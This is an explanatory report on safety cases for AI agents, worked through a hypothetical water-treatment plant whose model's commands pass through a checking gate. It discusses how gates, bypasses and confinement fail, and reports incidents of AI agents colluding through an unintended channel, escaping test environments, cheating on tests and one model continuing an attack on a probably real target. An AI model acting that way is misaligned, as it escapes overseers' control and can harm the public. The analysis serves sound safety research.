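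A safety case describes one configuration, and ordinary improvements can invalidate it. The examples in the table would all look harmless to someone thinking only about M's dose commands.

| Change | Example at the plant | What it can break |
|---|---|---|
| A new tool | M may order chemicals and chooses a stronger chlorine solution | The same pump setting now adds more chlorine, so the limit of 3 no longer holds |
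| A new reader of outputs | A contractor's program reads the schedule and shuts filters | The program changes the water flow, and with it the dose, without passing C |
| A new credential | C's manufacturer gets a remote login and also receives M's fault reports | M's reports can influence someone who can change C's settings |
| A more capable model | The plant replaces M | Tests of people, confinement and side channels used a weaker model |

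The stronger chlorine solution shows why the plant should search the whole graph again instead of checking only the new part. The supervisor still approves every pump setting, and C's proof is still valid, but the pump's limit assumed a fixed concentration.

The proof about C still holds after the model is replaced, because it covers every possible agent. But the supervisor's measured error rate can no longer be relied on, because the new model may write more persuasive reports, which could reach her through the operator. The inventory also needs another search, since a more capable model may find a use for a shared service that the analysts had dismissed as harmless.

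The plant's staff may not know that their model has changed. Lee and colleagues note that suppliers can update hosted models outside the customer's control. C can require the model's version number with each command and refuse commands from versions the safety case doesn't cover, but the staff have to trust the supplier to report the version correctly.

For RobotCorp, any change to the model version, the surrounding software or the agent's permissions triggers a new evaluation. Until the agent passes, it may propose code but not add it to the product. M is already limited to proposing, so the plant needs a stricter rule. Until the safety case is valid again, the plant can refuse M's commands, withhold M's new schedule entries and have staff set the dose without M's reports.

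Permissions also grow gradually because people get used to a system that works. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) reports that the company routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have rejected a year earlier. According to Anthropic, better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, while greater access has increased the damage they could do. If failures become a tenth as likely but could do a hundred times the damage, the expected loss is ten times higher. An expiry date on the case, such as RobotCorp's three months, forces somebody to notice this growth even if no single change seemed important.

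### A gate that checks every action and still judges badly

Suppose the case succeeds and every path passes through a gate. What happens next depends on the gate's decisions. Let *n* be the number of harmful actions that a model attempts in a year, β the share that take a path without a gate, and *m* the share of the rest that the gate wrongly approves. The expected number that take effect is

*n* × (β + (1 − β)*m*).

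With 200 attempts, β = 0.1 and *m* = 0.05, the result is 29 harmful actions. Closing the bypass reduces this to 10, while making the gate perfect but leaving the bypass open reduces it to 20. If the model learns to use the bypass every time, all 200 attempts succeed, however good the gate is. Complete mediation is therefore necessary for the gate's error rate to be a useful measure of safety, but even with complete mediation, the gate still approves ten harmful actions.

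A November 2026 study tested gates that try to judge better by predicting consequences. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, ran four language models as agents on two sets of simulated tasks, one of digital office work and one of household chores. They compared three arrangements:

1. The agent acted without outside predictions.
2. The agent could ask a second model to predict an action's consequences, and could ignore the answer.
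3. A gate obtained a prediction for every eligible action and blocked those it judged unsafe. The agent could then revise a blocked action and submit it again.

The table compares how the agents did without predictions and with the gate. For office work, it gives scores out of 100 for following the safety rules and for completing the task. For household chores, it gives the share of attempts confirmed as both successful and safe.

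| Agent's model | Office safety, without → with gate | Office completion, without → with gate | Safe household successes, without → with gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

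The gate made all four agents safer at office work, though two of them completed noticeably less of it. On household chores, it clearly helped only Gemini, and GLM did worse. With the gate, the models also processed about 6.3 times as much text on office tasks and 3.2 times as much on household tasks. Optional predictions did even less for safety. They lowered the office safety scores of Qwen and GLM, and agents that received a prediction usually changed their action without making it safer.

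Poor predictions are part of the problem. In a separate test of seven prediction models on recorded tasks, most actions were harmless, so a model could be accurate overall and still miss many of the risky ones. Several models were much worse at detecting risks more than one step ahead. A gate that relies on such a model can approve every step of a harmful plan, even though it reviews each one.

Zhao and colleagues then tampered with the predictions that the gate and the Qwen agent received. Replacing the content with irrelevant text raised the office safety score from 85.1 to about 88.6 but lowered completion from 82.4 to about 71.9. Fully inverting the predictions gave the highest safety score, 90.1, but lowered completion to 13.7. An agent that does very little breaks few rules, so a safety score alone is poor evidence of good judgement. For the water plant, where failing to dose is also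 dangerous, a safety case that reported only the safety score would be seriously misleading.

Trying the action in an isolated copy of the environment, instead of relying on the prediction, did not solve the problem either. The safety score was 84.7, and some runs still broke the rules at later steps. Knowing an action's immediate effect is not enough if the harm depends on what follows.

These results mean that a safety case needs evidence about the gate's decisions over whole tasks, as well as evidence that every action reaches the gate. They don't show that every predictive gate would fail, because the predictors were general-purpose language models, whereas the Scientist AI proposal depends on a specially trained one.

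### How much safety separation can provide

Researchers disagree about whether separating reasoning from action can provide most of an AI system's safety. *Parallax*, whose protection comes from outside the model, supports the view that it can for current agents. Eric Drexler makes a similar argument about far more capable systems in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. He would divide large tasks so that competing AI models propose plans, people choose among them with advice from other AIs, specialised agents carry out the steps, and further systems monitor the work and report to people.

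Drexler argues that safety doesn't require aligning a superintelligent AI (making its aims match human purposes), because nobody has to put so much ability into a single entity with its own goals. He also thinks alignment wouldn't be enough, because careless or malicious people could still build something dangerous. He does value progress on alignment, partly because better-aligned AI is more useful and useful AI will help with safety.

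The AIs might collude against the people overseeing them, but Drexler argues that this depends on the design. Collusion is easier among a few similar systems that communicate freely and can observe one another's actions over many rounds. Using many different systems with opposing tasks and few channels between them makes it harder, especially if a single critic can expose the plan. He thinks engineers have good reason to choose the safer arrangement anyway, because competing proposals and independent critics also improve the answers.

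The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident partly supports Drexler, because the agents cooperated under several of the conditions he associates with collusion, including shared aims and a channel they could use repeatedly. But OpenAI never intended that channel to exist, so Drexler's argument relies on complete mediation between the AIs as well as between each AI and the world. His argument also leaves people to choose a plan on advice from AI, so AI output can still affect the world through human judgement.

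Lu and Bengio want to combine separation with more trustworthy models, independent checks, monitoring and governance. They attribute recent incidents partly to the models and partly to the systems around them. In their account, cheating on a test is mainly a failure of the model, and weak access checks are a failure of the system, while a failure to stop and ask for help can involve both.

Their best evidence for this view comes from tests at Anthropic in which a configuration error left the internet reachable. An older Claude model continued its attack after recognising that the target was probably real. In another of the incidents, a newer model reached the same conclusion and stopped. Confinement had failed in both cases. The comparison covers only two incidents, but it suggests that a model's own restraint can limit the damage when a gate is missing.

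It is hard to decide how much credit a safety case should give that restraint, since a model that behaves well in tests may behave differently in service. The water plant can benefit from a more trustworthy M without changing any sub-claim. But if its operators removed the check at B because M seemed reliable, the case would depend on behaviour that nobody can yet verify well.

Other writers doubt that existing confinement methods can hold the most capable agents. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, says that using a virtual machine "won't work", quoting the security company Trail of Bits. The company concluded from its tests that an ordinary virtual machine has too many exploitable features to contain an agent skilled at cyberattacks. The finding challenges designs such as the *Kairos* monitor, whose guarantees assume that the agent cannot escape its virtual machine.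 It is weaker evidence against confinement built from a small, verified core, although such a core would run far less of the software that agents normally use.

Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* raises a broader doubt. Barrett and colleagues interpret it as arguing that a superintelligent AI would understand people better than people understood it, and would overpower any oversight. They regard the recent escapes from test environments more as failures of security engineering than as a new kind of problem, but accept that human concepts might be inadequate for a superintelligent AI.

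A theorem that holds for every agent also holds for a superintelligent one, but only while its assumptions about hardware, software and people remain true. A more capable agent would have more ways to make them false, and tests on current models cannot show which ways it would find. The plant's safety case should therefore state which models its evidence covers and lapse when the plant connects a more capable one.
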